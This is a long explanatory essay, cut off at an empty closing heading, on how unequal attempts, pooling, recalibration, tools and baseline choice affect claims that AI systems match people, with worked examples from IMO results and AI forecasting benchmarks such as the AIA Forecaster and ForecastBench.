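# Unequal effort and post-processing in comparisons of human and AI performance

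## What an equal comparison between people and AI would hold fixed

Studies compare people with AI systems on tasks such as forecasting elections, diagnosing patients, writing programs and changing people's opinions. The results reflect ability, but they also reflect what the researchers let each side do before the scoring. Suppose a person answers 100 questions once each and gets 50 right. A model answers each question ten times, with only its best answer counted, and gets 89 right. If it had answered each question only once, it would have got about 20 right.

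An *arm* is one side of such a comparison, made up of the people or the models together with their tools, time, attempts and any processing of their answers. The *human baseline* is the measured human performance against which researchers compare the AI system, which in the example is the person's 50. A *parity claim* is a claim that an AI system performs at least as well as a named group of people. *Elicitation* is the effort to get the best performance out of a model or a person, and in the example nearly all of it went to the model. Much of a model's elicitation is done through its *scaffold*, the software that gives it tools and prompts, runs it several times and combines the results. *Post-processing* is anything done to answers after they are produced and before they are scored.

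A *matched protocol* gives people and the AI system the same resources and processes their answers in the same way, or measures every difference. In the Google DeepMind framework *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) ask that people get the same instructions, worked examples, response format and outside tools as the system. They do not mention the number of attempts or how answers are processed afterwards, though either can change a score substantially.

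### Repeated attempts, and who picks the best one

If a model solves a problem with probability p on one attempt, and its attempts are independent, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds is called pass@k, and *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) states it in this form:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt at a question has a probability p = 0.2 of passing, the probability of passing at least once is 0.20 with one attempt, 0.67 with five and 0.89 with ten. The person in the example, with p = 0.5, would pass 99.9% of the questions at least once in ten independent attempts, although a person's second try at a question is rarely independent of the first.

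The formula applies to each problem separately, so using it with an average success rate can mislead. A model that solves half of the problems 40% of the time and never solves the others also averages 20%. Its pass@10 is only about 50%, because more attempts don't help with the problems it never solves.

Researchers have to estimate p from a sample, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) found that putting the measured success rate into the formula consistently underestimates pass@k. The paper's estimator takes n samples, counts the c correct ones, and computes the chance that k samples picked at random from the n include at least one correct one: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For ten samples with two correct, this puts pass@5 at 0.78, where the simple formula gives 0.67. The samples must still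 be separate draws from the model on the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against treating the test cases within one submission as attempts.

A high pass@k means that a set of k answers usually includes a correct one, but a user still needs a way to find it. In *best-of-n*, a system produces n answers and keeps one, and whether the gain carries over outside the study depends on how that answer is chosen. A programmer can run each candidate program on public tests, and a second model can act as judge. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026), an AI system built predictive models for nine scientific tasks, and the researchers kept the best of five attempts. They chose it by its score on validation data, which are separate from the final test, so anyone using the system could have made the same choice. The kept attempts averaged 0.90 on a scale where 0 is a trivial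 predictor and 1 is a published deep learning method.

*Oracle selection* relies on information that nobody would have in real use, such as the true score. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best single model scored 90.5%, but choosing the right answer whenever at least one of fifteen models gave it would score 98.4%. A lawyer without the answer key would not know which answers to choose.

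Pass@10 counts a problem as solved if any of ten attempts is correct, so it is a fair measure in fields where users can tell which attempt is correct. In formal mathematics, they can use a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. If one proof in ten is sound, the software accepts it and rejects the rest, so pass@10 comes close to what a user gets. There is no such checker for a legal opinion or a ten-year forecast, so pass@10 in those fields assumes a way of picking the correct answer that users don't have.

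### Averaging and recalibration

*Ensembling* combines several answers to the same question, for example by taking their mean or median. It needs no answer key, and it works because independent errors fall on both sides of the truth and partly cancel. An error that all the estimates share pushes every one of them the same way, and the mean keeps it. If each estimate has an error with standard deviation σ, and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of the mean of n estimates has variance

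σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If a single estimate has a typical error (σ) of 10 percentage points, the mean of ten independent estimates has a typical error of 3.2 points. If the estimates' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the mean's typical error is 7.4 points, and adding more estimates can't bring it below 7.1.

Language models share many of their errors. In the Colombian test, models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote of all fifteen scored 84.3%, worse than the best model alone. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated link, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. In a small exploratory test in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), all four models missed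 the same 6 of 46 science questions, and the wrong answers that models shared tended to be confident ones. People can share errors too, for example when they all read the same newspaper. A comparison should therefore score the individual members of each arm as well as the pool, to measure how much the arm gains from pooling.

The usual measure for forecasts is the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Averaging even two people's forecasts helps. If one says 90%, the other says 50% and the event happens, their scores of 0.01 and 0.25 average 0.13, but their mean forecast of 70% scores 0.09.

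*Recalibration* adjusts stated probabilities by a formula, usually Platt scaling, to better match how often events happen. Suppose that events to which a model assigns a 70% probability happen 85% of the time. Its expected Brier score on them is 0.150. Changing each 70% forecast to 85% lowers the score to about 0.128 without adding any information about individual events. Applying the same formula to the forecasts of equally underconfident people would improve their scores by the same amount.

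### Tools, time, pay and practice

Other inequalities arise while the people and AI systems are still working on the task. The most visible is unequal access to tools and references, which does not always favour the AI. In the AgentDS data science competition, described in the *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026), people could form teams of up to four, use any AI tools and make up to 100 submissions per challenge over ten days. The organisers then ranked AI systems working alone against those teams, so a win for the teams would be a win for people with access to AI over AI alone.

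Time is harder to equalise, since an hour means different things to a person and to a computer. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compared an AI solver with past contestants at the International Olympiad in Informatics. The contestants had five hours a day for three tasks, while the solver gave one response per run. It isn't obvious which side had the advantage. Money is another measure that applies to both people and AI, and it can reveal large differences. Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, recalls that OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on a set of ARC puzzles, which test abstract reasoning with coloured grids, at an estimated computing cost of nearly $5,000 per puzzle. Few studies would pay a person that much for a puzzle, and a participant on a small flat fee has little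 reason to spend a second hour on a hard one.

Practice and instructions also differ between people and AI. A developer may try many wordings of a prompt before settling on one, while the people in the study read their instructions once. But professionals bring years of training from outside the study.

### Who stands for each side

The term "human-level" is meaningless unless the comparison specifies which humans. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Forecasting studies often use *superforecasters*, people selected for their unusually accurate past forecasts. The programming comparison reported two baselines, the mean of all contestants and the mean of the gold medallists, roughly the top twelfth.

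Selecting results after the fact is a bigger problem. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) took its human times from the five fastest solvers of each problem on a website of mathematical programming puzzles, so the times represent only the fast end of the distribution. These solvers could also guess repeatedly against the site's automatic checker without an explicit penalty, and some may have used AI.

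The AI results have the same weakness when researchers test many systems and compare the best one with people. If fifteen models have identical ability and each score has an independent chance error of about 2 points, the highest score will be about 3.5 points above their true level on average. Testing the winner on a fresh set of questions removes this advantage. On the human side, reporting checklists such as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) cover how many people took part, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them.

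### Deployed systems and individual skill

How much an inequality matters depends on what the comparison is for. A hospital deciding whether to buy a diagnostic program wants to know which complete system does better as deployed. If the program averages ten runs, the inequality is harmless as long as the hospital will also get ten runs at a price it can afford. But a scientist who wants to know whether the model has more skill than a doctor can't fairly compare the average of ten runs with one doctor, since averaging the judgments of ten doctors might have helped as much. Oracle selection spoils both comparisons, because no buyer can reproduce it.

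A comparison meant to inform deployment should also give doctors the resources they have at work, including reference books, colleagues and the option of ordering another test, because the hospital's alternative to the program is a doctor with those resources. If the plan is for doctors to use the program, the relevant study is an *uplift trial*, which compares people who have AI assistance with people who do not.

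Burnell and colleagues favour testing whole systems, partly because developers often do not disclose how their systems work and the parts may not separate cleanly. They concede that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

Measuring skill does not always require identical conditions. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does when asked to show it. Babies, for example, stare longer at an object that floats without support because they know it should fall, but they still drop their toys because they lack motor control. Firestone's "species-fair" comparisons accommodate such limits in three ways: putting humanlike constraints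 on machines, putting machine-like constraints on people, and adapting the task to each. The ARC puzzles were adapted in this way. People see coloured grids, while the successful AI systems received the same grids as arrays of digits, because in 2025 models did much worse with the images. Giving people and models the same images would have made the conditions more equal, but it would have tested the models' visual perception along with their reasoning. Firestone wrote mainly about machines that fail in odd ways, but the argument also applies to people, since someone who runs out of time may well have known how to finish.

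### Terence Tao's altered Olympiad

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had scored 35 out of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), enough for a gold medal. The mathematician Terence Tao, a former IMO gold medallist, responded by asking what would happen if the students took the exam under different rules. Normally, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems on each of two days. They work with pen and paper and cannot communicate with teammates or their team leader. Tao listed seven changes to these conditions, and each has a counterpart in AI testing.

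| Tao's change to the students' exam | Counterpart in an AI arm |
|---|---|
| Several days for each problem, or a machine that speeds up time | More computing, or faster computing |
| The leader rewrites the problems in an easier format | Translation into a format that suits the model |
| Calculators, algebra software, proof assistants, textbooks, internet | Tools in the scaffold |
| The six students work together and share progress | Parallel runs that exchange results |
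| The leader suggests approaches and steps in when a student is stuck | Hints in the prompt, or human intervention |
| All six submit, and the leader sends in only the best solution | Best-of-n |
| The leader withdraws the team silently if no solution is good enough | Unreported failures |

Tao wrote that students who might not reliably win bronze under the standard rules could reliably reach gold under some other formats. He concluded that one should be wary of simple comparisons between AI models, or between models and contestants, unless they use a controlled test method that the competing teams did not choose.

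According to company statements collected in the blog post *google and openai get 2025 imo gold*, OpenAI's model tackled the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in the two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet, and three former medallists graded its proofs. Google's model explored and combined several solutions in parallel, and its instructions included general hints on IMO problems. IMO coordinators graded its answers. But the mathematician Emily Riehl reported in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* (2025) that the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisation could not validate the methods, the amount of computing or the absence of human involvement. Riehl added that contestants would probably score higher too if several could work separately and submit only the best solution.

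The blog post accepts Tao's points but disputes how much they matter. It counts parallel runs as fair because AI systems can use them in the real world. It also argues that nearly all high school students would still score zero under most of Tao's changes. This is a good reply to the view that the format explains the whole result. It is a weaker reply to the claim that AI matches gold medallists, because Tao's changes could raise a bronze-level team to gold level.

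A year later, in July 2026, Huawei and Xiaohongshu said that their models had earned full marks on that year's problems, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest*. Seven of the 666 human contestants also earned full marks. The companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam and had to submit by a deadline, and Xiaohongshu said that the rules strictly forbade human intervention, as reported in InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). Such a ban rules out the coaching on Tao's list, but it does not by itself limit how many solutions a system may draft before submitting one. The number of drafts matters a good deal when comparing the model's skill with that of the seven students, though it matters little to someone who just wants an Olympiad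 problem solved.

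## Forecasting: how recalibration changed two claims of parity

Because a forecast is a number, researchers can improve it with a formula after the forecaster has answered. In two well-known comparisons, an AI system trailed a group of human forecasters until its developers recalibrated its answers. The first team, in 2024, did not recalibrate the human forecasts, while the second, in 2025, also published a version of the comparison in which it recalibrated them too.

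### How Platt scaling changes a forecast

Platt scaling works on the odds of an event, which are p/(1 − p) for an event with probability p. In its simplest form, it multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a constant a to get a new probability p′:

log[p′/(1 − p′)] = a × log[p/(1 − p)]

A constant above 1 moves forecasts away from 50%, towards 0% or 100%, which forecasters call *extremising*. A constant below 1 moves them towards 50%. A forecast of exactly 50% does not change in either case. A fuller version also adds a second constant to the log odds, which shifts all the forecasts towards "yes" or towards "no".

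Suppose a model gives an event a 70% chance and the constant is √3, about 1.73. The odds are 2.33 and their natural logarithm is 0.85. Multiplying the logarithm by 1.73 gives 1.47, which corresponds to odds of 4.34 and a probability of 81%.

| | Brier score at 70% | Brier score at 81% |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.090 | 0.035 |
| The event does not happen | 0.490 | 0.660 |

The change worsens the score about three times as much when the event doesn't happen as it improves the score when the event does. It improves the expected score only if events that the model puts at 70% happen more than about 76% of the time, the midpoint between the old and new forecasts. If they happen exactly 70% of the time, the expected score gets worse, from 0.210 to 0.223. Scaling also never moves a forecast across 50%, so it can't correct one that is on the wrong side.

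### The 2024 claim of superhuman forecasting

In September 2024, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, announced a forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) called the bot superhuman because it did about as well as crowds of experienced forecasters, and crowds usually do better than individuals. The bot ran on GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model. It searched for news, summarised the facts, weighed reasons for and against the event, and settled on a probability after a final check.

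Phan and colleagues compared a forecasting bot with the crowd on Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, using 177 past questions from the site. The Brier scores in their technical report, *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*, were 0.0999 for the bot, 0.0952 for the crowd, and 0.0934 for the bot after Platt scaling. The crowd led by 0.0047 before Platt scaling, which was applied only to the bot's forecasts, and the bot led by 0.0018 afterwards. That is a very small lead on 177 questions. If just one event that the bot gave a 90% chance had not happened, the bot's average score would have been 0.0045 worse.

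The announcement used a different measure. It reported an accuracy of 87.7% (± 1.4) for the bot and 87.0% for the crowd, but did not define accuracy. A commenter on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a copy of the announcement on the forum LessWrong, guessed that accuracy meant the average probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecaster can raise that average by exaggerating. For events that happen 70% of the time, honest forecasts of 70% average 0.58, while inflated forecasts of 81% average 0.63.

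FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, published a critique of the bot and of three earlier papers the same month. It declared a conflict of interest at the start, because much of its own work would be obsolete if a simple program around a language model could forecast at a superhuman level. FutureSearch suggested asking whether the AI would still beat the crowd if the human forecasts got the same post-processing. It did not run this test, and the answer isn't obvious. Scaling would have hurt the crowd if its forecasts were already well calibrated. If they were underconfident, scaling could have helped, and the crowd needed to gain only 0.0018 to draw level, just over a quarter of what the bot had gained.

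The claim had bigger problems than recalibration. Danny Halawi, the lead author of one of the three earlier papers, ran the bot's published code on 324 new questions, all opened after November 2023. According to Halawi's summary, which a commenter quoted under the LessWrong post, the bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141. Scores on different sets of questions are not comparable, since some questions are easier than others. But the gap of 0.054 between bot and crowd on the new set is about eight times the improvement from scaling on the old set. Another commenter wanted someone else to check the replication before relying on it.

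One likely reason for the better result on the original questions is leakage, which happens when a forecaster tested on past events gets information from after the forecast date. Phan and colleagues assumed that GPT-4o had no information from after October 2023. Halawi pointed out that it could name the person who replaced Kevin McCarthy as speaker of the US House of Representatives in late October, which was the subject of a test question. The news search may also have leaked information. A commenter searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran" with a cutoff of 1 October 2023, because one test question was whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. The first result was dated August 2022 but contained updates from April 2024. The commenter later found that the bot's code did check when articles were last updated, though probably not reliably.

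Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, acknowledge that the bot filters out articles containing obviously later information, but note that some leaks will get past the filter. The filter can also make the bot look better than it is. If an article originally pointed to the wrong outcome and someone later updated it, the filter removes it from the search, so the bot never reads the misleading version. Even unaltered articles can leak later information, because today's search engines rank old pages using what later became important. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages dated before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the Covid-19 pandemic.

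Paleka and colleagues also warn that a model may find human forecasts in its training data or search results. It would then match the crowd partly by copying it, which is a serious problem for a claim of parity on questions from the crowd's own website. Leakage of outcomes can also make recalibration look more useful than it is. A model that has picked up hints of the outcome but still gives cautious probabilities will look underconfident, and scaling those probabilities will improve its score more than it would on real future events.

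### Why pooled human forecasts also gain from recalibration

AI forecasts often improve with scaling. Metaculus found that scaling improved the Brier scores of its tournament bots on yes-or-no questions by an average of 0.016, more than three times the gap that FiveThirtyNine had to close. But before language models could forecast, researchers were already pushing pooled human forecasts towards the extremes, for reasons that apply to any crowd.

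The first reason given in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) is that probabilities stop at 0% and 100%, so random errors near the ends of the scale mostly push the average towards the middle. If the evidence supports 95% and three people say 80%, 95% and 99%, their mean is 91%. The median is still 95%, so this reason does not apply to medians.

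The second reason is that people have different information. A sensible forecaster who knows they may be missing facts that others have will stay closer to 50%. A simple average of such forecasts is then too close to 50%, because the group as a whole knows more than any one member. Suppose two people start from even odds, and each then learns something different that justifies 70%. Someone with both pieces of evidence could multiply the odds (2.33 × 2.33 = 5.44) and reach 84%. The two forecasts still average 70%, which Platt scaling with a constant of 2 raises to 84%.

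In this example, the right constant is the number of people when their evidence is fully independent, and 1 when they have all read the same newspaper. Real groups fall in between, so researchers usually estimate the constant from past questions. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* reports that Satopää and colleagues (2014) found that extremising gave the best combined forecasts on a collection of geopolitical questions. The post also cautions that the constant is an extra free parameter. An analyst who picks it after seeing the outcomes will always find one that does at least as well as no scaling.

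Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, looked for an extremising factor that needs no past data. They asked how much a method is guaranteed to improve on the *prior*, the estimate one would make before hearing any of the experts, as a share of the improvement possible with all the experts' information. They assumed that each further expert's information adds less than the last. With five experts, trusting one at random guarantees 20% of the possible improvement, and averaging them guarantees 34%. Averaging and then extremising guarantees 41%, but requires knowing the prior. The best factor in their proof depends on the number of experts and approaches √3 as that number grows.

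For its 2025 comparison, the Bridgewater team took its constant from this result but used it in a different formula. Neyman and Roughgarden multiply the distance between the average forecast and the prior, while Platt scaling multiplies the log odds and so always moves the forecast away from 50%. If the prior is 80% and the experts average 70%, Neyman and Roughgarden's formula with a factor of √3 lowers the estimate further, to about 63%. Platt scaling with the same constant raises it to 81%. The theory therefore explains why some extremising is reasonable, but it does not show that √3 is the right constant for Platt scaling.

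### How the AIA Forecaster works

Bridgewater AIA Labs, part of the investment firm Bridgewater, built the AIA Forecaster. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) tested the system on ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions that superforecasters and members of the public had also answered. The paper concluded that the system performed as well as the superforecasters.

The system makes ten separate attempts at each question. In each, a copy of the model, usually OpenAI's o3, chooses its own news searches, follows up on the results, and gives a probability with its reasoning. Another copy, the supervisor, reads the reasoning from all ten attempts and looks for disagreements, such as two attempts that rely on different historical frequencies. It then searches for evidence to settle them and proposes a revised forecast. The system uses the revision if the supervisor reports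 high confidence in it, and otherwise uses the mean of the ten original probabilities.

The last step is Platt scaling with the constant √3. Alur and colleagues added it because language models hedge, which they think is probably a result of training on human feedback. In one example, the model's reasoning put a 14-year-old swimming record's chance of surviving any given week above 99%, but its final forecast was 97%, to allow for unknowns.

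On the 498 questions of the original ForecastBench set, the complete system scored 0.1076. The superforecasters scored 0.1110. These were pooled forecasts too, since the human score comes from the median of about eight superforecasters per question, with a minimum of three. Alur and colleagues also tested parts of the system separately on the same questions:

| Test | Version | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
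| Pooling | One forecast | 0.1182 |
| | Mean of ten | 0.1140 |
| | Median of ten | 0.1138 |
| Supervisor | None | 0.1199 |
| | Picks one of the ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
| | Combines them without new searches | 0.1168 |
| | Searches to settle disagreements | 0.1125 |
| Recalibration | None | 0.1140 |
| | Constant learned from another set of questions | 0.1104 |
| | Constant fixed at √3 | 0.1076 |

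The rows do not form a single sequence of improvements. The two tests that start from an unpooled forecast give it different scores, 0.1182 and 0.1199. The final score of 0.1076 also appears in the recalibration test, where Alur and colleagues attribute it to scaling the mean of ten forecasts. The tests therefore can't show how much of the final score comes from the supervisor.

Pooling and recalibration each improved the score by more than the 0.0034 that separates the complete system from the superforecasters. Without recalibration, neither the mean of ten forecasts (0.1140) nor the supervisor (0.1125) reached the superforecasters' 0.1110. Best-of-n, in which the supervisor had to pick one of the ten forecasts, did hardly better than a single forecast and clearly worse than the plain average. There was no checker for forecasts, so the supervisor had no reliable way to recognise the best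 one.

How forecasts are pooled matters just as much for human forecasts. Alur and colleagues scored the general public's forecasts at 0.145 using the median of about 49 people and at 0.159 using the mean. The difference of 0.014 is four times the AI's lead over the superforecasters. For the superforecasters, the median was better than the mean by only 0.0013.

### Recalibrating the superforecasters

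Alur and colleagues avoided the flaw in the 2024 comparison by also applying Platt scaling to the superforecasters' medians. Citing FutureSearch's critique, they wrote that a fair comparison arguably requires this. They tried a range of constants, and the superforecasters scored best with 1.72, close to √3, but still slightly worse than the AI.

This test is fairly generous to the superforecasters, because Alur and colleagues chose their constant to fit the known outcomes, while the AI's constant was fixed. The two constants are so close that both sets of forecasts were adjusted by practically the same formula. But the superforecasters' best constant must have improved their score, so the AI's lead is smaller than 0.0034. The superforecasters' medians were underconfident too, so hedging on these questions was not limited to language models.

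The AI hedged more than the superforecasters. Its own best constant was 2.27, so it gains more from recalibration, and which side leads depends on whether both are recalibrated. Without scaling, the superforecasters lead the AI's supervisor by about 0.0015. When both sides are scaled, the AI leads by less than 0.0034. Both comparisons treat the two sides equally, but the first counts good calibration as part of a forecaster's skill. The second treats poor calibration as a fault that anyone can correct with a formula, and it is more relevant to someone who will use the forecasts, provided the constant also works on new questions.

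It is not clear that √3 will work as well on other questions. When Alur and colleagues instead learned the constant from an older set of questions, the AI scored 0.1104, only 0.0006 ahead of the unscaled superforecasters. Rescaled superforecasters might well have beaten that. Fixing the constant at √3 avoided tuning it to the test, but the number comes from a different formula, so its good fit here may be partly luck.

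### How strong the evidence of parity is

The difference between the AI and the unscaled superforecasters is not statistically significant (p = 0.15), and Alur and colleagues describe the two as statistically indistinguishable. This does not show that they are equal, because a small or noisy study can fail to detect a large difference.

FutureSearch's critique gives an extreme example from a paper by Schoenegger and colleagues, which compared a group of language models with a human crowd on 31 questions. The paper counted the two as equivalent if their Brier scores were within 0.081 of each other. The human crowd scored 0.19, so a forecaster who says 50% every time, which scores 0.25, would also have counted as equivalent to the crowd.

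The AIA result is much more precise than that. If the significance test was two-sided, its p-value implies a 95% range from about 0.001 in the superforecasters' favour to about 0.008 in the AI's. This range includes uncertainty from the choice of questions but not variation between runs of the model. On a later ForecastBench set of 602 questions, the AI again had the better score, 0.1099 against 0.1152 (p = 0.09).

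On the 76 questions in the original set that came from prediction markets, where people bet on events, the superforecasters were slightly ahead, 0.0740 to 0.0753. The AI's score matches that of a version given the market price in its prompt. The version without the price scored 0.085. If the run on all 498 questions also used these prices, they improved the AI's overall score by about 0.0015, nearly half of its lead. The superforecasters could presumably have looked up public market prices themselves, in which case the prices did not give the AI an unfair advantage.

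Like the 2024 test, this one used past events, so answers could leak. Alur and colleagues checked for leaks far more thoroughly than Phan and colleagues had. They used a language model to flag suspicious search results, checked 502 results by hand, and estimated that about 1.65% contained later information. In one case, a search with a cutoff in July 2024 returned a chess player's results from January 2025. Without the supervisor and recalibration, dropping everything the model had flagged barely changed the score, from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Replacing the forecasts on the most suspicious questions with 50% raised it to 0.1166. These checks address visible leaks but can't rule out the subtler influence of search rankings.

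Leakage can inflate a forecasting score. On a harder set of 1,610 questions that Alur and colleagues built from prediction markets, one open-weight OpenAI model scored 0.1076, better than the market's 0.1106. They then found that about 17% of the model's searches had leaked later information, affecting 57% of the questions, and discarded the result. The AIA Forecaster scored 0.1258 on this set, worse than the market.

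Testing on events that have not happened yet avoids the problem. In August 2025, Alur and colleagues ran their system on open prediction markets, 64 of which closed within days. On those, it scored 0.1002, against 0.1111 for the market prices, but 64 questions were too few to show which was more accurate, and no superforecasters took part. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, a team of ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots in a live tournament in spring 2026, but the margin was not statistically significant.

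## Forecasting: pooled people against pooled bots

Since 2024, two projects have compared people with AI systems on questions about future events, which avoids the leaked answers that can affect tests on past events. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares each new AI system with forecasts that superforecasters made in July 2024. In FutureEval, run by Metaculus, a team of professional forecasters and a team of bots answer the same questions in the same weeks. By summer 2026, neither project had found a statistically significant difference between its best AI entries and its human forecasters, but the two results are not equally strong evidence.

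### How ForecastBench got its human baseline

ForecastBench releases a new set of questions every two weeks. Half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The rest are dataset questions, which a program generates from public data. An example is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% in a month.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) recruited 39 superforecasters for nine days to provide its human baseline. Each first worked alone on 20 questions drawn at random from a set of 200. About halfway through, they could see one another's forecasts and reasons, discuss them, and answer more questions. The baseline is the median forecast on each question, which pools only about eight people because no question went to all 39.

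AI teams get their questions 24 hours before the deadline, which leaves too little time to answer them all by hand. The teams can also improve a system and enter it again in a later round, while the superforecasters' answers have not changed since July 2024.

### From single models to refined ensembles

At first, the inequality favoured the people. In the 2024 results, the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.092, against 0.114 for the best AI entry, which was a single model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answering from one prompt. Pooling may explain some of the superforecasters' lead, but probably not all of it, because Karger and colleagues also pooled nine AI forecasts, from three models and three prompts, and that pool did not make the top ten.

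The gap was still there a year later. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported scores of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for the superforecasters. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and the institute projected that they would match the superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028.

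Schoenegger and colleagues, whose wide margin for equivalence FutureSearch criticised, had already pooled both sides in a 2023 tournament. They compared the median forecast of 12 language models with the forecasts of a crowd of 925 people, as Douven (2026) recounts in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*. If any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the larger crowd has only a small advantage. The mean of 12 forecasts then has a typical error 74% as large as one forecaster's, compared with 71% for the mean of 925.

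By 2026, the leading ForecastBench entries were no longer single models. The tournament leaderboard allows tools, extra context, fine-tuning (further training for the task) and ensembles. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, then searches for recent information and filters it. Several models then make forecasts, and another model uses their reasoning to produce a final probability. The design resembles the AIA Forecaster's. Cassi kept refining it during the first half of 2026, so the comparison was now between a tuned ensemble and a two-year-old human median.

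### The July 2026 announcement

In early July 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander declared in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that bots had caught up with the best human forecasters (Alexander, 2026). Two weeks later, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. It tested whether each leading system was as accurate as the superforecasters and could not reject equal accuracy for any of them. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

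The superforecasters still led the table that the institute posted with the news, which is reproduced in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). The p-value of 0.14 for the DeepMind system means that if it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, they would lead by at least this much about one time in seven, so the result is weak evidence of a human lead. The case for parity is stronger for Cassi, because the gap between it and the superforecasters was smaller relative to the noise.

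Results differed by type of question. On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard. The institute gives this result less weight because language models are well suited to looking up data and working out historical frequencies. Market questions more often need judgment about one-off events. On those, Cassi became the first named system to rank above the superforecasters.

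The two sides answered different questions, so ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty. For market questions, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on questions where the market scored 0.1003, for an adjusted score of −0.0173. Cassi's adjusted score, on later questions, was −0.0220. These figures come from Dominus's August analysis of the benchmark's public data in *The Copier Line* (2026). The 95% ranges, −0.035 to −0.002 for the superforecasters and −0.040 to −0.006 for Cassi, overlap almost completely.

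Much of that uncertainty comes from the human side. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August 2026, yet they count for half of the overall score, as much as 521 dataset questions. Testing more AI systems can't make the market half of the superforecasters' score more precise.

The published scores can also mislead, because only scores from the same day are comparable. ForecastBench reports them on a scale from 0 to 100, where always answering 50% earns 50. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gave the superforecasters 80.3 on market questions and the nearest AI entry 75.8. By August the superforecasters had 75.6 and Cassi had 76.6. The superforecasters' score fell even though their forecasts were fixed. Dominus traces the drop to the conversion to the 0 to 100 scale, which adds back the average difficulty of all market questions,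 and that average had risen by more than a third.

The institute cautioned that the ranges overlap, that the result fits parity better than an AI lead, and that extrapolating from 2024 becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. On 19 November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions. The ForecastBench evidence at that point was still the July announcement.

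### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments and companies, so it has a commercial interest in superforecasters staying ahead of AI. *Not So Fast*, its reply to the announcement, objects that the institute compared constantly improving systems with a snapshot of people who worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and the reply cites randomised trials in which teams beat individuals.

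"Largely alone" is an overstatement, since the second half of the nine days was a group stage. Neither side updated its forecasts, since AI systems also submit only one set per round. A client who hires superforecasters for months would get something better than the baseline, but could also get updates by running a bot every morning. The complaint about the snapshot is harder to answer. Superforecasters in 2026 have better search tools, and de Neufville reports that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. Nobody knows how well superforecasters would do on the current questions.

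The number of AI entries is also a problem. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster who warned that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". The warning applies to claims of parity as well as claims of an AI lead. As more systems that are slightly worse than the superforecasters enter, it becomes more likely that at least one will score close enough by chance to seem equal to them.

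### What each side added to the market price

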